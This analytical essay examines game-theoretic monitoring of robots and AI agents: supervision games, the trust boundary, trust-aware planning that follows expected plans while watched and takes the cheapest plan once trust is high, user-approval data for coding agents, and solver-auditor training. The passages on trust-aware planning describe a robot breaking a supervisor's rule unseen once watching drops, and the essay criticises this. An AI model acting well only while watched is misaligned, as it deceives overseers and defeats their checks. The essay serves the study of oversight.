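The trust boundary is the line 10qN − 3qE = 5.74, where making two trips and using the tray are equally good for the robot. On one side, the robot makes two trips because the supervisor looks often enough, and on the other it uses the tray.

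Sengupta and colleagues give the matrices and the equation of the boundary. Most of the other results below are calculations from their numbers and do not appear in their papers.

If the supervisor only checks plans, qE is 0 and qN can be as high as 0.574, so checking 42.6% of plans is enough. The average cost is 0.426 × 0.95, or about 0.40. If the supervisor only watches executions, qN is 1 − qE and the equation becomes 13qE = 4.26, so watching 32.8% of executions is enough. The average cost is then 0.328 × 8, or about 2.62.

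Watching can deter the robot even if it is done less often than checking would need to be, because a robot stopped midway has also wasted 3 units of effort. But watching once costs the supervisor more than eight times as much as checking once. Along the boundary, the supervisor's average cost is about 0.40 + 6.77qE, so any watching raises the cost of deterrence.

The researchers say that the least demanding strategy for the supervisor lies on the boundary line. With their numbers, it is at the end where the supervisor only checks plans. The optimum used in their experiments, 0.327, matches the more demanding end, although participants had a single option to "monitor" that covered both checking and watching.

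Either end is better than constant supervision. Zahedi and colleagues associate work on explicable plans with always checking the plan, and work on legible motion with always watching the execution. A strict supervisor would pay 0.95 per delivery for always checking the plan and 8 for always watching the execution.

### The boundary as a commitment

The trust boundary is what an inspector gains by committing to an inspection rate before the inspectee chooses. The robot gains 4.26 by cutting corners if nobody looks and loses 5.74 if the supervisor checks, so von Stengel's formula gives the same inspection rate, 4.26/(4.26 + 5.74) = 42.6%.

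In the mixed equilibrium without a commitment, the supervisor checks at the same rate, but the robot sometimes takes the risky plan. If the robot does so with probability p, the supervisor's expected loss is 0.95 + 0.885p from checking and 20p from not checking. These are equal when p is 0.95/19.115, or about 5%, which makes the expected loss about 0.99.

| Strict supervisor's strategy | Robot's reply | Supervisor's average cost |
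|---|---|---|
| Never look | Risky plan | 20 |
| Commit to checking 42% of plans | Risky plan | 12.4 |
| Commit to checking 43% of plans | Safe plan | 0.41 |
| Commit to checking every plan | Safe plan | 0.95 |
| Commit to watching 33% of executions | Safe plan | 2.64 |
| Mixed equilibrium, checking 42.6% of plans | Risky plan 5% of the time | 0.99 |

Commitment cuts the strict supervisor's loss by more than half without any additional checking. The robot's average payoff is −17.80 with or without commitment.

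A supervisor who checks 42% of plans instead of 43% loses about 12 points per delivery, while one who checks half loses only about 0.07. Checking half also keeps the robot to the safe plan if its saving is as much as 5 instead of 4.26. Some margin is sensible, because the supervisor is unlikely to know the robot's saving to two decimal places.

### The case against a mixed equilibrium

Sengupta and colleagues reject the mixed equilibrium, arguing that if the robot takes the risky plan with any probability above zero, nobody can guarantee that its behaviour will be acceptable to every supervisor. With their numbers, the robot would take the risky plan in 5% of deliveries and the supervisor would miss 57% of those, so about one delivery in 35 would break the strict supervisor's rule unseen.

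This is a good reason to prefer a robot that always makes two trips. The robot's behavior in a mixed equilibrium is also odd, because the supervisor's payoffs determine how often the robot takes the risky plan. If the supervisor lost 200 instead of 20 from an unseen violation, the robot would take that plan only about once in 210 deliveries.

But the researchers also use the argument to distinguish their approach from security games, and it is less convincing for that purpose because only the watcher randomises in both. The airport police commit to a random patrol and the attacker then chooses one target, just as the supervisor commits to a random check and the robot then chooses one plan.

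The mixed equilibrium also has the advantage that neither side gains by departing from it. At the trust boundary, the robot always makes two trips, so the supervisor could save 0.40 per delivery by not looking, unless a commitment rules this out.

### Making the rate believable

The boundary works only if the robot knows the rate of checking and believes it. Zahedi and colleagues compare the robot to a child who studies instead of watching television because the parents may come back. That child has probably seen the parents come back before, but the supervision game has only one round, so the robot has no past checks from which to estimate the rate and must rely on what the supervisor announces.

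Von Stengel suggests a verifiable random device, which here could be a program that randomly selects 43% of plans and holds each one until the supervisor approves it. This would also remove the supervisor's temptation to stop checking, since the robot couldn't start a selected plan without approval.

In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) also assume that the inspector tells the inspectee about the procedures in advance, and find that the inspectee then complies under reasonable assumptions. Unlike the supervision game, their model allows for false alarms.

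The supervisor would need to check more plans if it sometimes made mistakes. If a strict supervisor missed the problem in one risky plan out of five, only 80% of its checks would deter the robot, and it would need to check about 53% of plans. Wrongly rejecting safe plans matters less. If the supervisor did that in one check out of ten, making two trips would be slightly less attractive to the robot, and the required rate would rise from 42.6% to about 45%.

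### A robot that doesn't know its supervisor

The published boundary conflicts with one of the game's rules. The robot isn't supposed to know whether its supervisor is strict or lenient, and Sengupta and colleagues put the chance of each at one half. But they calculate the boundary from the strict supervisor's matrix alone, as if the robot were certain that a check would end in rejection.

Suppose instead that the robot believes its supervisor is lenient with probability r, and that a strict supervisor would check a share c of plans. With a lenient supervisor, the risky plan is worth −13.54 whether anyone looks or not. With a strict one, each check lowers its value by 10. The risky plan is therefore worth −13.54 − 10c(1 − r) on average, and the robot prefers the safe plan only if

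c > 0.426/(1 − r)

| Chance that the supervisor is lenient | Plans a strict supervisor must check | Cost to the strict supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42.6% | 0.40 |
| 25% | 56.8% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 85.2% | 0.81 |
| 57.4% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Above 57.4% | No rate is enough | – |

If half of supervisors are lenient, as the researchers assume, a strict supervisor has to check about 85% of plans, twice the published rate of 43%. At the published rate, the robot would always take the risky plan. A strict supervisor has to check more when more colleagues are lenient, because each check is then less likely to harm the robot.

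When the lenient share is above 57.4%, the robot takes the risky plan even if every strict supervisor checks every plan. Watching the execution could still deter it up to a lenient share of about 67%, because the robot loses more if it is stopped midway than if its plan is rejected. But above about 59%, watching would leave a strict supervisor worse off than checking and rejecting every plan.

The published boundary is right if the robot can tell that its supervisor is strict. An announcement might be enough, since a lenient supervisor has no reason to check. The supervisor could also say that the tray isn't acceptable. The robot has reason to believe this claim, because a lenient supervisor who isn't going to look gets 0 from either plan and so gains nothing by making it falsely.

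In their workshop paper, Sengupta and colleagues object that a robot told about a constraint may still not comply, because third parties may have given it other constraints. Zahedi and colleagues add that the robot and supervisor would need a two-way channel, so that the robot could find conflicting constraints and explain them to the supervisor. The results support the objection, since a robot that knows the rule still breaks it unless the supervisor checks 42.6% of plans. But stating the rule halves the checking that a strict supervisor has to do, from 85% of plans to 43%.

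### A pure equilibrium after all

Uncertainty about the supervisor also affects the claim that the game has no pure equilibrium. *To Monitor Or Not* states that the game has none "with the probability of (1 − r)", where 1 − r is the chance that the supervisor is strict. Zahedi and colleagues reword this to say that there is none if some possible supervisors would find the risky plan unacceptable.

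Both versions of the proof treat the strict and lenient supervisors separately. Only the lenient supervisor's matrix has a pure equilibrium, in which the robot takes the risky plan and the supervisor doesn't look. But the robot has to choose a plan before it knows which supervisor it has. An equilibrium of the whole game therefore consists of one choice for the robot, one for a strict supervisor and one for a lenient supervisor.

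Suppose 60% of supervisors are lenient and never look, 40% are strict and always check, and the robot takes the risky plan. The robot's average cost is 0.6 × 13.54 + 0.4 × 23.54, or 17.54. Switching to the safe plan would raise it to 17.80. A strict supervisor's cost is 1.835 and would be higher if they watched or didn't look instead. A lenient supervisor's cost is zero. Nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is a pure equilibrium, even though the strict supervisors find the risky plan unacceptable.

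The same holds whenever more than 57.4% of supervisors are lenient. If half are lenient, the proposition is correct. The robot's average cost with the risky plan would be 18.54 if strict supervisors always checked, so it would switch to the safe plan. Strict supervisors would then stop checking, and the cycle would begin again.

Zahedi and colleagues allow for a pure equilibrium when r is close to 1, but call that case highly unrealistic. In this equilibrium, the robot takes the risky plan and the supervisor doesn't look. They give two conditions for it. First, the supervisor must do better by not looking, averaged over both expected models, which with their numbers needs a lenient share of more than 95%. Second, the robot must prefer the risky plan even if the supervisor checks it, which needs a share of more than 57.4%, the same threshold as above. Between 57.4% and 95%, a supervisor who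 averages this way would check, and the robot would still take the risky plan, which is also a pure equilibrium.

In these equilibria, no violation goes unseen as long as strict supervisors check. But every strict supervisor still receives a plan they have to reject. Checking filters out these plans but doesn't deter the robot from proposing them, and a strict supervisor incurs a loss of 1.835 each time instead of the 0.40 implied by the trust boundary.

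So the result depends heavily on r, and the researchers' method of obtaining it is open to question. They define r as the share of possible expected models in which the risky plan is acceptable. The example has two models, and the plan is acceptable in one, so r is one half. But a count of models doesn't reflect how many supervisors hold each one. If nine in ten supervisors were relaxed about coffee, r would still be one half. Listing a second strict model, say one that also banned hot drinks near parcels, would lower r to one third even if no supervisor's expectations changed.

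### Where the numbers come from

The researchers measured some of the costs and chose others. The execution costs, 10 for the risky plan and 14 for the safe one, could represent fuel. The planning program took 0.177 seconds to find the risky plan and 0.19 seconds to find the safe one. The researchers rescaled these times to 3.54 and 3.80 so that they could add them to the execution costs. Of the robot's total saving of 4.26, 4 therefore comes from the shorter route and only 0.26 from easier planning.

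They set the supervisor's cost of checking a plan in proportion to the time the computer needed to find it, reasoning that plans that take longer to find also take a person longer to assess. The costs of 0.885 and 0.95 are five times that time in seconds. Computing time is a weak basis for the supervisor's most important cost. A person can see at a glance that the coffee and the parcel share a tray, however long the computer took, and might need several minutes to assess a plan that the computer found at once.

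If checking cost ten times as much, or 9.5 for a safe plan, deterring a robot known to face a strict supervisor would cost about 4.05 by checking and 2.62 by watching, so watching would be the better method. The boundary wouldn't move, because it depends only on the robot's costs.

The amount of watching depends on the length of the corridor, which the researchers set at 2 units. The safe plan involves two more trips along it, so watching takes 8 units instead of 4. A strict supervisor stops the risky plan after 1.5 units, when the robot tries to load the tray. The blame of 20 is based on how many preconditions and effects of actions differ between the strict and lenient models.

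The boundary depends most on the robot's penalty for missing the goal, which the researchers set at 20, twice the cost of carrying out the risky plan. If the penalty is G, a supervisor whom the robot knows to be strict must check a share of 4.26/(G − 10) of plans, which is 85% for a penalty of 15, 43% for 20 and 21% for 30. If the penalty is below 14.26, even checking every plan isn't enough, because the penalty is less than the cost of making two trips.

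The two players' payoffs are also based on different assumptions about what happens after the supervisor rejects a plan. The researchers set the supervisor's inconvenience equal to that of checking or watching a safe plan, because the supervisor must then make the robot carry one out. But the robot's payoff includes a penalty for failing to deliver and leaves out the two trips. If it included the trips and no further penalty, the robot would lose 3.54 + 17.80 = 21.34 from a rejected plan instead of 23.54, and the supervisor would need to check about 55% of plans instead of 43%.

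For a larger task, the planning program might take too long to find the exact plans. Sengupta and colleagues suggest estimating the costs by solving a simplified version of the problem, and acknowledge that the resulting monitoring strategy may not be the best one. Because the robot's behaviour changes abruptly at the boundary, a slight underestimate of its saving can lead the supervisor to choose a monitoring rate too low to stop it cutting corners.

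### One delivery or many

The model describes a single encounter between a supervisor and a robot that have not interacted before. It fits a rented robot on its first day, but not one that delivers coffee to the same office every morning.

With several deliveries, the robot can find out what kind of supervisor it has. Suppose it thinks strict and lenient supervisors are equally likely, strict ones check every plan, and it can learn which kind it has only by proposing the tray. If there were only one delivery, it would make two trips, because proposing the tray takes an average effort of 18.54, which is 0.74 more than the safe plan. But half the time, proposing the tray would reveal a lenient supervisor and save the robot 4.26 on the next delivery, an average gain of 2.13. One further delivery therefore makes the experiment worthwhile, so a rate of checking that deters the robot when there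 is one delivery no longer does when there are two. The robot would not need to experiment if the supervisor had told it the rule for checking.

Zahedi and colleagues suggest that the boundary is still useful in repeated encounters when the stakes are high or changes in trust are hard to observe. They would represent the supervisor's changing trust by adjusting the uncertain costs in the matrix.

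They also warn that a robot could repeatedly make the safe choice until the supervisor stopped looking, then take the risky plan when the stakes were high. This strategy relies on the supervisor looking less often after a run of good behaviour. A supervisor who kept to an announced rate of checking would prevent this, provided the rate was high enough for the job where cutting corners would save the most effort.

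## How do people watch a robot, and what changes as they come to trust it?

The trust boundary gives the rate at which a supervisor should check a robot's work. People may not find that rate on their own, or keep to it after a long run of good deliveries. *Computational Accounts of Trust in Human AI Interaction* (Zahedi, 2023) reports several experiments on how people actually monitor a robot.

### An hour of watching or grading

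In one experiment, 32 graduate students in engineering divided an imaginary hour between monitoring a delivery robot and grading exam papers for pay. On a screen, they saw what they would earn under each of the robot's plans and a warning that the robot might take the risky plan if they monitored too little. Based on the trust boundary, the best division was to monitor for 32.7% of the hour, just under 20 minutes. Each student made five attempts and saw the result after each one.

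On the first attempt, 5 students monitored the robot for close to the optimal time. Another 18 monitored for longer to be safe, and 9 monitored too little, so the robot took the risky plan and failed. By the last two attempts, few students monitored for less than a quarter of the hour or more than three quarters.

Zahedi concludes that people can't find the optimal strategy on their own. The evidence is mixed, because by the fourth attempt about 55% of the students had come within five percentage points of it at least once. Missing the optimum can also be reasonable. Monitoring for slightly less than 32.7% of the hour led to the risky plan and a large loss, while monitoring for slightly more gave up only a little grading pay, so students unsure of the exact threshold had good reason to stay well above it.

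Some students took risks anyway. Fifteen of them earned a high average but kept trying shorter monitoring times, which sometimes led to a heavy loss. Sengupta and colleagues, who published an earlier account of the experiment, warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the students had neither money nor a reputation to lose. Most of them finished all five attempts within five minutes. Of the 31 who answered a question about software that recommended a strategy, 24 said they would use it.

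### Ten steps

The researchers then tested such a recommendation with 26 students, who watched a simulated robot cross a map one step at a time. The safe plan took 29 steps and the risky one 22. At any step, they could stop watching to label images, which earned up to 200 points, depending on how many steps were left. If they watched for fewer than ten steps, the robot took the risky plan and they lost 200 points. Half of the students learned that ten steps was the recommended minimum, while the others knew only that the robot's behaviour depended on how long they watched.

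Over seven rounds, the students with the recommendation stayed closer to ten steps than those without it. In the last round, the 90% confidence interval for their average distance from ten was −1.3 to 2.4 steps. People evidently follow a good recommendation when given one. But the experiment doesn't test the game theory behind the number, because the researchers had programmed the robot to behave well from ten steps on. The students without the number also had reason to watch for longer, since they lost about 7 points for an extra step and 200 for stopping too soon.

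The published test statistics can't be used to check these comparisons, because they are almost certainly significance thresholds rather than results. A t statistic measures a difference relative to its uncertainty, and with a given number of degrees of freedom each t value corresponds to one p-value. But Zahedi prints the same t of 1.78, with 12 degrees of freedom, beside p = 0.004 for the group without the recommendation and p = 0.279 for the group with it. In a one-tailed test with 12 degrees of freedom, 1.78 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The 1.71 printed for the other comparisons is the threshold for 24 degrees of freedom, although a test on the 32 students in the grading experiment would have 31.

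### Trust and the decision to look

Neither experiment measured trust. To measure it, Zahedi had 62 students supervise a robot for ten rounds and fill in a short questionnaire after each round about how predictable and dependable the robot was and how much faith and trust they had in it. Their answers gave a score between 0 and 1.

The students earned 100 points when the robot reached its goal and another 100 if they labelled images instead of watching. They lost 200 points if the robot failed while they weren't watching, and earned 50 for stopping a failing robot. If the robot fails with probability f, watching earns 100(1 − f) + 50f = 100 − 50f points on average. Labelling earns 200(1 − f) − 100f = 200 − 300f, because the students kept their labelling points when the robot failed. The two are equal when f is 0.4, so a student who cared only about points would watch when the chance of failure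 seemed higher than 40% and label images otherwise.

The students didn't switch so sharply.

| Trust score | Rounds in which students watched |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 57% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 28% |

The students' watching declined slowly over the lower three levels of trust and then halved. In the delivery game, a supervisor whom the robot knows to be strict has to watch about 33% of executions to deter it. The students watched more than that at every level except the highest. Their incentives differed from that supervisor's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ordinary supervisors may cross the trust boundary only once they trust the robot a great deal.

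The link between trust and watching was weak for individual choices. The correlation was −0.21, so trust accounted for about 4% of the variation. The robot also had a different task at each trust level, so some of the drop in watching at the top of the trust range may be due to the task rather than trust.

### Planning around the supervisor's trust

A robot that knows these percentages can take them into account. In trust-aware planning, Zahedi, Verma and colleagues treat a long series of tasks as a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose results depend only on the current state and the action taken. It has the following parts:

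1. The states are the supervisor's levels of trust. The experiments used the four levels in the table above.
2. Each level comes with a task. The robot can do it by a perfectly explicable plan, by its own cheapest plan or by a compromise between them.
3. At each level, the supervisor watches with a certain probability, written ω, which falls as trust rises.
4. If the robot follows the explicable plan, trust rises by one level. If it takes another plan and nobody watches, trust also rises, because the supervisor learns only that the robot finished the job. If the supervisor does watch, trust stays the same or falls, and it is more likely to fall the stranger the plan looks.
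5. The average cost of a plan is (1 − ω) × (its full cost) + ω × (its cost under observation). If the supervisor stops the robot, the second cost consists of the steps taken so far and a penalty for missing the goal.
6. The robot chooses a plan for each level so as to minimise the total cost of all its tasks, with later tasks counting for less.

The table below applies this to the four tasks in the experiment by Zahedi, Verma and colleagues. The plan costs and watching rates are theirs, and they estimated the watching rates without the data from the trust-aware robot. For illustration, suppose a supervisor who sees the lowest-cost plan always stops it halfway, and the penalty is 20.

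| Trust level | Chance of watching | Cost of explicable plan | Cost of cheapest plan, unwatched | Average cost of cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 72% | 8 | 6 | 18.3 |
| Second | 64% | 12 | 6 | 16.8 |
| Third | 52% | 17 | 8 | 16.4 |
| Highest | 23% | 500 | 19 | 21.4 |

At the two lower levels, the robot does what the supervisor expects, because the chance of being stopped outweighs what it would save with a more efficient plan. At the two upper levels, it takes the most efficient plan. This policy is still the best when the robot plans for future tasks, counting each half as much as the one before. Most of the settings tested gave the same policy.

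In another of their examples, a rover on Mars can carry several samples at once, but its supervisor believes that it has to empty its store before taking another. The best policy was to follow the longer plan that the supervisor expected at every level of trust except the highest. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected cost of 179, compared with 416 for a rover that always did what the supervisor expected.

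### An experiment with four robots

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues recruited 79 students to supervise one of four robots for ten rounds. One robot followed the trust-aware policy, one always took the explicable plan, one always took the optimal plan and one chose between those two plans at random. The students' map differed from the robot's, and in three of the four tasks the robot's optimal route was impossible on theirs.

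The researchers excluded students who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of it. The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that 52 students remained.

| Robot | Recruited | Analysed | Trust in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-aware | 24 | 18 | 0.74 |
| Random | 20 | 11 | 0.546 |
| Always cheapest | 17 | 13 | 0.385 |
| Always explicable | 18 | 10 | not stated |

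By the end, people trusted the trust-aware robot significantly more than they trusted the random robot or the one that always took its most efficient plan. Trust rose fastest for the always-explicable robot. Its lead over the trust-aware robot wasn't statistically significant, but with only 28 people in the comparison, that is weak evidence that the two build trust equally well.

The exclusions are a bigger problem. People who trust a robot watch it less, so a rule that excludes those who rarely watched tends to exclude the most trusting. The rule removed almost half of the students who had the always-explicable robot and a quarter of those who had the trust-aware one.

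The robot's effort plus the minutes that the students spent watching averaged 155.97 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170.20 for the always-explicable one, about twenty times as much. Nearly all of this gap comes from the task for the highest trust level, where the explicable plan takes 500 units of effort and the least demanding plan takes 19, because the researchers assigned a very high effort to getting through rubble that wasn't on the students' map. In the other tasks, the explicable plan takes between 2 and 9 units more than the least demanding one.

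An average total cost of 3,170 means the always-explicable robot did the high-cost task about six times in ten rounds. If that task's explicable plan had cost only twice as much as its lowest-cost plan, as in the second and third tasks, the total would have been roughly 300. The trust-aware robot would still have done better, but only by a factor of two.

The always-explicable robot also never explained anything in the experiment, an odd restriction given that the model allows a robot to explain its lowest-cost plan instead of following the expected one. The robot went through the rubble at a cost of 500, when a short message about the rubble might have let it take the route with a cost of 19.

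### The same conduct, judged differently

In both the supervision game and trust-aware planning, the robot does what the supervisor expects while somebody is likely to look, and otherwise does whatever uses the fewest resources. In their work on the supervision game, Zahedi and colleagues warned of a robot that behaves well until its supervisor stops looking. The trust-aware planner calculates when a robot should start to do this, and in the experiment the resources saved count as a success.

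Zahedi, Verma and colleagues assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, so a route that looks impossible on the supervisor's map is actually a good one. The supervisor would presumably approve of it after seeing the right map. But the strict supervisor's ban in the office errand is a rule, and being right about every fact in the building would not entitle the robot to break it.

The planner, like model reconciliation, treats an outdated map and a ban alike. On the errand, it would have the robot make two trips until the supervisor relaxed, then switch to the tray. With the table's watching rates and policy, the robot settles over a long series of tasks into taking its least-effort plan about 85% of the time, and the supervisor misses two thirds of those occasions. This saves a lot of walking if the supervisor's map is outdated. But if there is a ban, the robot breaks it unseen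 in 57% of its deliveries, and each time the supervisor's trust rises or stays at its maximum.

Zahedi's definition of appropriate trust helps to show what has gone wrong. A person trusts a robot to fulfil some "contract", such as reaching a goal, and that trust is appropriate when the person's estimate of the probability that the robot will fulfil the contract equals the actual probability. A supervisor who is 75% confident in the robot trusts it too little if the contract is to reach the goal and the robot always does, but far too much if the contract is to follow the route the supervisor expects and the robot has stopped doing so. The experiment's questionnaire measured only trust in general, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

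Zahedi, Verma and colleagues themselves address over-trust. They write that a robot may work towards complete trust only because they assume its model is correct, and that this assumption can fail. They propose that a robot unsure of its model should allow for a small chance of failing while nobody is watching, and attach a high penalty and a rapid loss of trust to such a failure. If the penalty is large enough, the robot would no longer try to win complete trust.

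The penalty needed depends on the robot's own estimate of the risk. Suppose the most efficient plan saves 9 units over the expected plan and nobody ever watches. If the robot estimates that the efficient plan has a 1% chance of failing and the expected plan has none, a penalty above 900 is enough to keep it to the expected plan. If it estimates the chance at 0.1%, the penalty has to exceed 9,000. If it is wrongly certain that the efficient plan can't fail, no penalty will change its choice. The penalty also addresses mistakes about the task, so it does nothing about a robot that knows the rule and gains by breaking it.

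### Complacency and habit

Research on automation distinguishes two forms of over-trust. Complacency is checking a system less than its reliability justifies, and automation bias is accepting its output over other evidence. In trust-aware planning, people watch a robot less because they trust it more, but people also watch less for reasons other than trust. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how software developers work with AI coding agents, people monitor automation less closely when busy with something else, and pay less attention to a warning each time it reappears.

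Coding agents write and run code on a user's behalf, and many ask for permission before each action. They provide data on supervision in ordinary work, whereas the robot experiments had students playing a game. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, analysed the use of the company's own agent, Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

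Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how they oversee the agent, from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though not every interruption is supervision. In 17% of cases the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because the user already had enough help. The count of interruptions also leaves out mistakes that users didn't notice.

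The shift towards automatic approval resembles the decline in watching among the students who trusted their robot most, but it may have a different cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 80 of 290 reports about agents and users' files involved actions the user had approved automatically. Some of these users knowingly accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. A planner that took their automatic approval as a sign of high trust would be wrong.

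Asking for approval doesn't ensure that anybody checks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

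Anthropic published these results to explain why an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace manual approval as the default. The testers were also working in a test environment, and might have been more careful on their own projects. Still, the decline is hard to attribute to growing trust in the agent's judgement, since it set in within a single session.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action individually, and they still let through about 40% of the excessive ones, which is a high rate for only 18 prompts.

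Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. This lowered the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but 60% of the excessive actions went through. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly said yes when the agent asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead.

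A rule of "never" would have worked like the inspector's commitment, because it settles the matter before the agent acts. A rule of "ask" leaves the decision until refusing is most inconvenient. Some participants may also have been happy with the additional actions once they saw them. Yan counts any action outside the assigned task as excessive, even if the user would have welcomed it.

People seem to check whole plans more carefully than single actions. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission. They may reject many plans because they want something different, not because the plans are unsafe. But the difference fits the supervision game, in which checking a plan once takes the supervisor much less effort than watching the robot carry it out.

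The quality of checks matters as much as their number. In the delivery game, a supervisor whom the robot knows to be strict must reject at least 42.6% of risky plans to deter it. A supervisor who caught only 13.6% of them, like Anthropic's testers, couldn't deter the robot even by checking every plan. One who caught 89% would need to check only 48% of plans, chosen at random.

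## Can rewards and penalties make monitoring cooperative?

If a supervisor can't check a robot more often or more carefully, a designer can increase the robot's penalty for failing a check. In the supervision game of Sengupta and colleagues, the robot loses 20 if a strict supervisor stops it, and the supervisor has to check 42.6% of plans to keep it from using one tray. With a penalty of 40, the supervisor has to check only 4.26/(40 − 10), or 14.2%. The heavier penalty also helps if the robot doubts that its supervisor is strict. When half of all supervisors are lenient, a strict one has to check 28% of plans with a penalty of 40, compared with 85% with a penalty of 20.

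These figures assume the supervisor commits to a checking rate. Without this commitment, the two sides end up in the mixed equilibrium, where the heavier penalty achieves much less.

| Mixed equilibrium, strict supervisor | Penalty of 20 | Penalty of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans the supervisor checks | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| Deliveries with a risky plan | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Deliveries with a risky plan that nobody sees | 2.9% | 4.3% |
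| Supervisor's average loss | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Robot's average loss | 17.80 | 17.80 |

The robot takes the risky plan as often as before, but the supervisor now checks less, so a risky plan goes unseen in about one delivery in 23 instead of one in 35. The added blame exactly offsets the time the supervisor saves on checks.

### The paradox of penalties

This result is called the paradox of penalties. In the mixed equilibrium, the robot's rate of risky plans depends only on the supervisor's payoffs. Halving the burden of a check would cut the rate from 5% to 2.5%, but doubling the robot's penalty would not change it.

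Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, trace the argument to George Tsebelis, who used it to illustrate what he called the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. The fallacy is to treat an opponent as part of nature, which is all Crusoe faces when he is alone on his island. A driver commits it by estimating the chance of being caught speeding without considering that police patrol more when more people speed.

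The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit, because the inspectee then complies. A heavier penalty can't reduce violations, since there are none, but it lowers the cost of enforcing full compliance. For the strict supervisor, that cost falls from 0.40 to 0.13 per delivery.

Ishikawa and Fontanari dispute the paradox on other grounds. They replace calculating players with populations of citizens and inspectors who copy peers that are doing better than they are. In very large populations, crime and inspection cycle endlessly around the equilibrium. In smaller ones, chance eventually leaves either no criminals or only criminals, and this outcome is permanent because citizens then have no one different to copy. Crime is more likely to die out when penalties are either high or barely larger than the gain from the crime, and most likely to take over when they are in between.

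If there are very few inspectors per citizen, neither the penalty nor the gain matters. Crime then takes over if it starts below the equilibrium crime rate and dies out if it starts above it.

This reply suits a society better than a single robot. It depends on people never trying anything they haven't seen someone else do, whereas a planning program can find the one-tray route without having seen another robot use it. For the office errand, whether the supervisor can commit matters more.

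### Paying for good conduct

A reward can replace a penalty. Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 20 whenever a supervisor checks its plan and finds it acceptable. The supervisor then has to check 4.26/(10 + 20) of plans, or 14.2%, the same as with a penalty of 40. But with the reward, a robot that makes two trips gains from being checked, so it has a reason to welcome checks.

The bonus must not reduce the supervisor's payoff, and it wouldn't if it were only a number in the robot's reward function. If each successful check reduced the supervisor's payoff by one unit, checking would become less attractive, and the rate of risky plans in the mixed equilibrium would rise from 5% to almost 10%.

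Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes something similar for AI systems with unintended motives that are easy to satisfy. Developers would provide what the system wants and withhold it if they noticed dangerous behaviour. Besides giving the system an incentive to behave safely, this is expected to increase trust in later cooperation and make the system more willing to reveal such motives. But withholding the reward deters only behaviour that somebody notices, so developers would still need to check what the system does.

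### The solver-auditor game

Agarwal and colleagues let a designer set the payoffs of both the watched and the watcher. Both are AI models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to have the answer examined. The payoffs are as follows:

- The solver earns r_A if its answer is good or nobody audits it, and a lower amount, r_M, if an audit finds the answer bad.
- The solver also gains Ω from any bad answer. This stands for the tendency of ordinary training to favour a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance.
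- The auditor earns r_catch for exposing a bad answer, loses r_fp for challenging a good one and pays r_audit for every audit.

To say that a model "gains" here means only that training makes the behaviour more likely. The model needn't think about rewards at all.

The solver is indifferent when the expected penalty, the audit rate times (r_A − r_M), equals Ω. The auditor is indifferent when the expected reward for a catch equals the cost of auditing plus the expected loss from false alarms. Solving for the two rates gives

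share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

For example, suppose Ω is 1 and the penalty gap r_A − r_M is 4. Suppose also that the auditor gains 9 for a catch, loses 1 for a false alarm and loses 1 for every audit.

| Payoffs | Audit rate | Good answers | Bad answers that nobody audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 25% | 80% | 15% |
| Penalty gap doubled to 8 | 12.5% | 80% | 17.5% |
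| Reward for a catch raised to 19 | 25% | 90% | 7.5% |

As in the supervision game, doubling the penalty gap halves the amount of auditing but does not change the share of good answers. Giving the auditor a larger reward for catching bad answers does improve the answers.

The designer would most like good answers and no audits, but that can't be an equilibrium because an unaudited solver gains Ω from a bad answer. Training generally doesn't settle at the mixed equilibrium either, since the two models adjust to each other in small steps and can drift away from it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore keep changing the rewards during training to hold the pair close to good answers with few audits. A supervisor can also deal with this instability by committing to a fixed rate of checking, but Agarwal and colleagues prefer to train the auditor as well as the solver, because a solver can learn the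 weaknesses of a monitor that never changes.

### Fewer wrong programs, and fewer programs

They tested the method on programming problems, using a 7-billion-parameter language model as both solver and auditor. The solver writes a program or declines. The auditor either leaves the program alone or writes a test intended to make it fail. The designers assign a value of 1 to a correct program that the auditor leaves alone, 0.5 to a wrong program that it catches, 0.1 to declining, −0.3 to a false alarm and −1 to a wrong program that the auditor misses.

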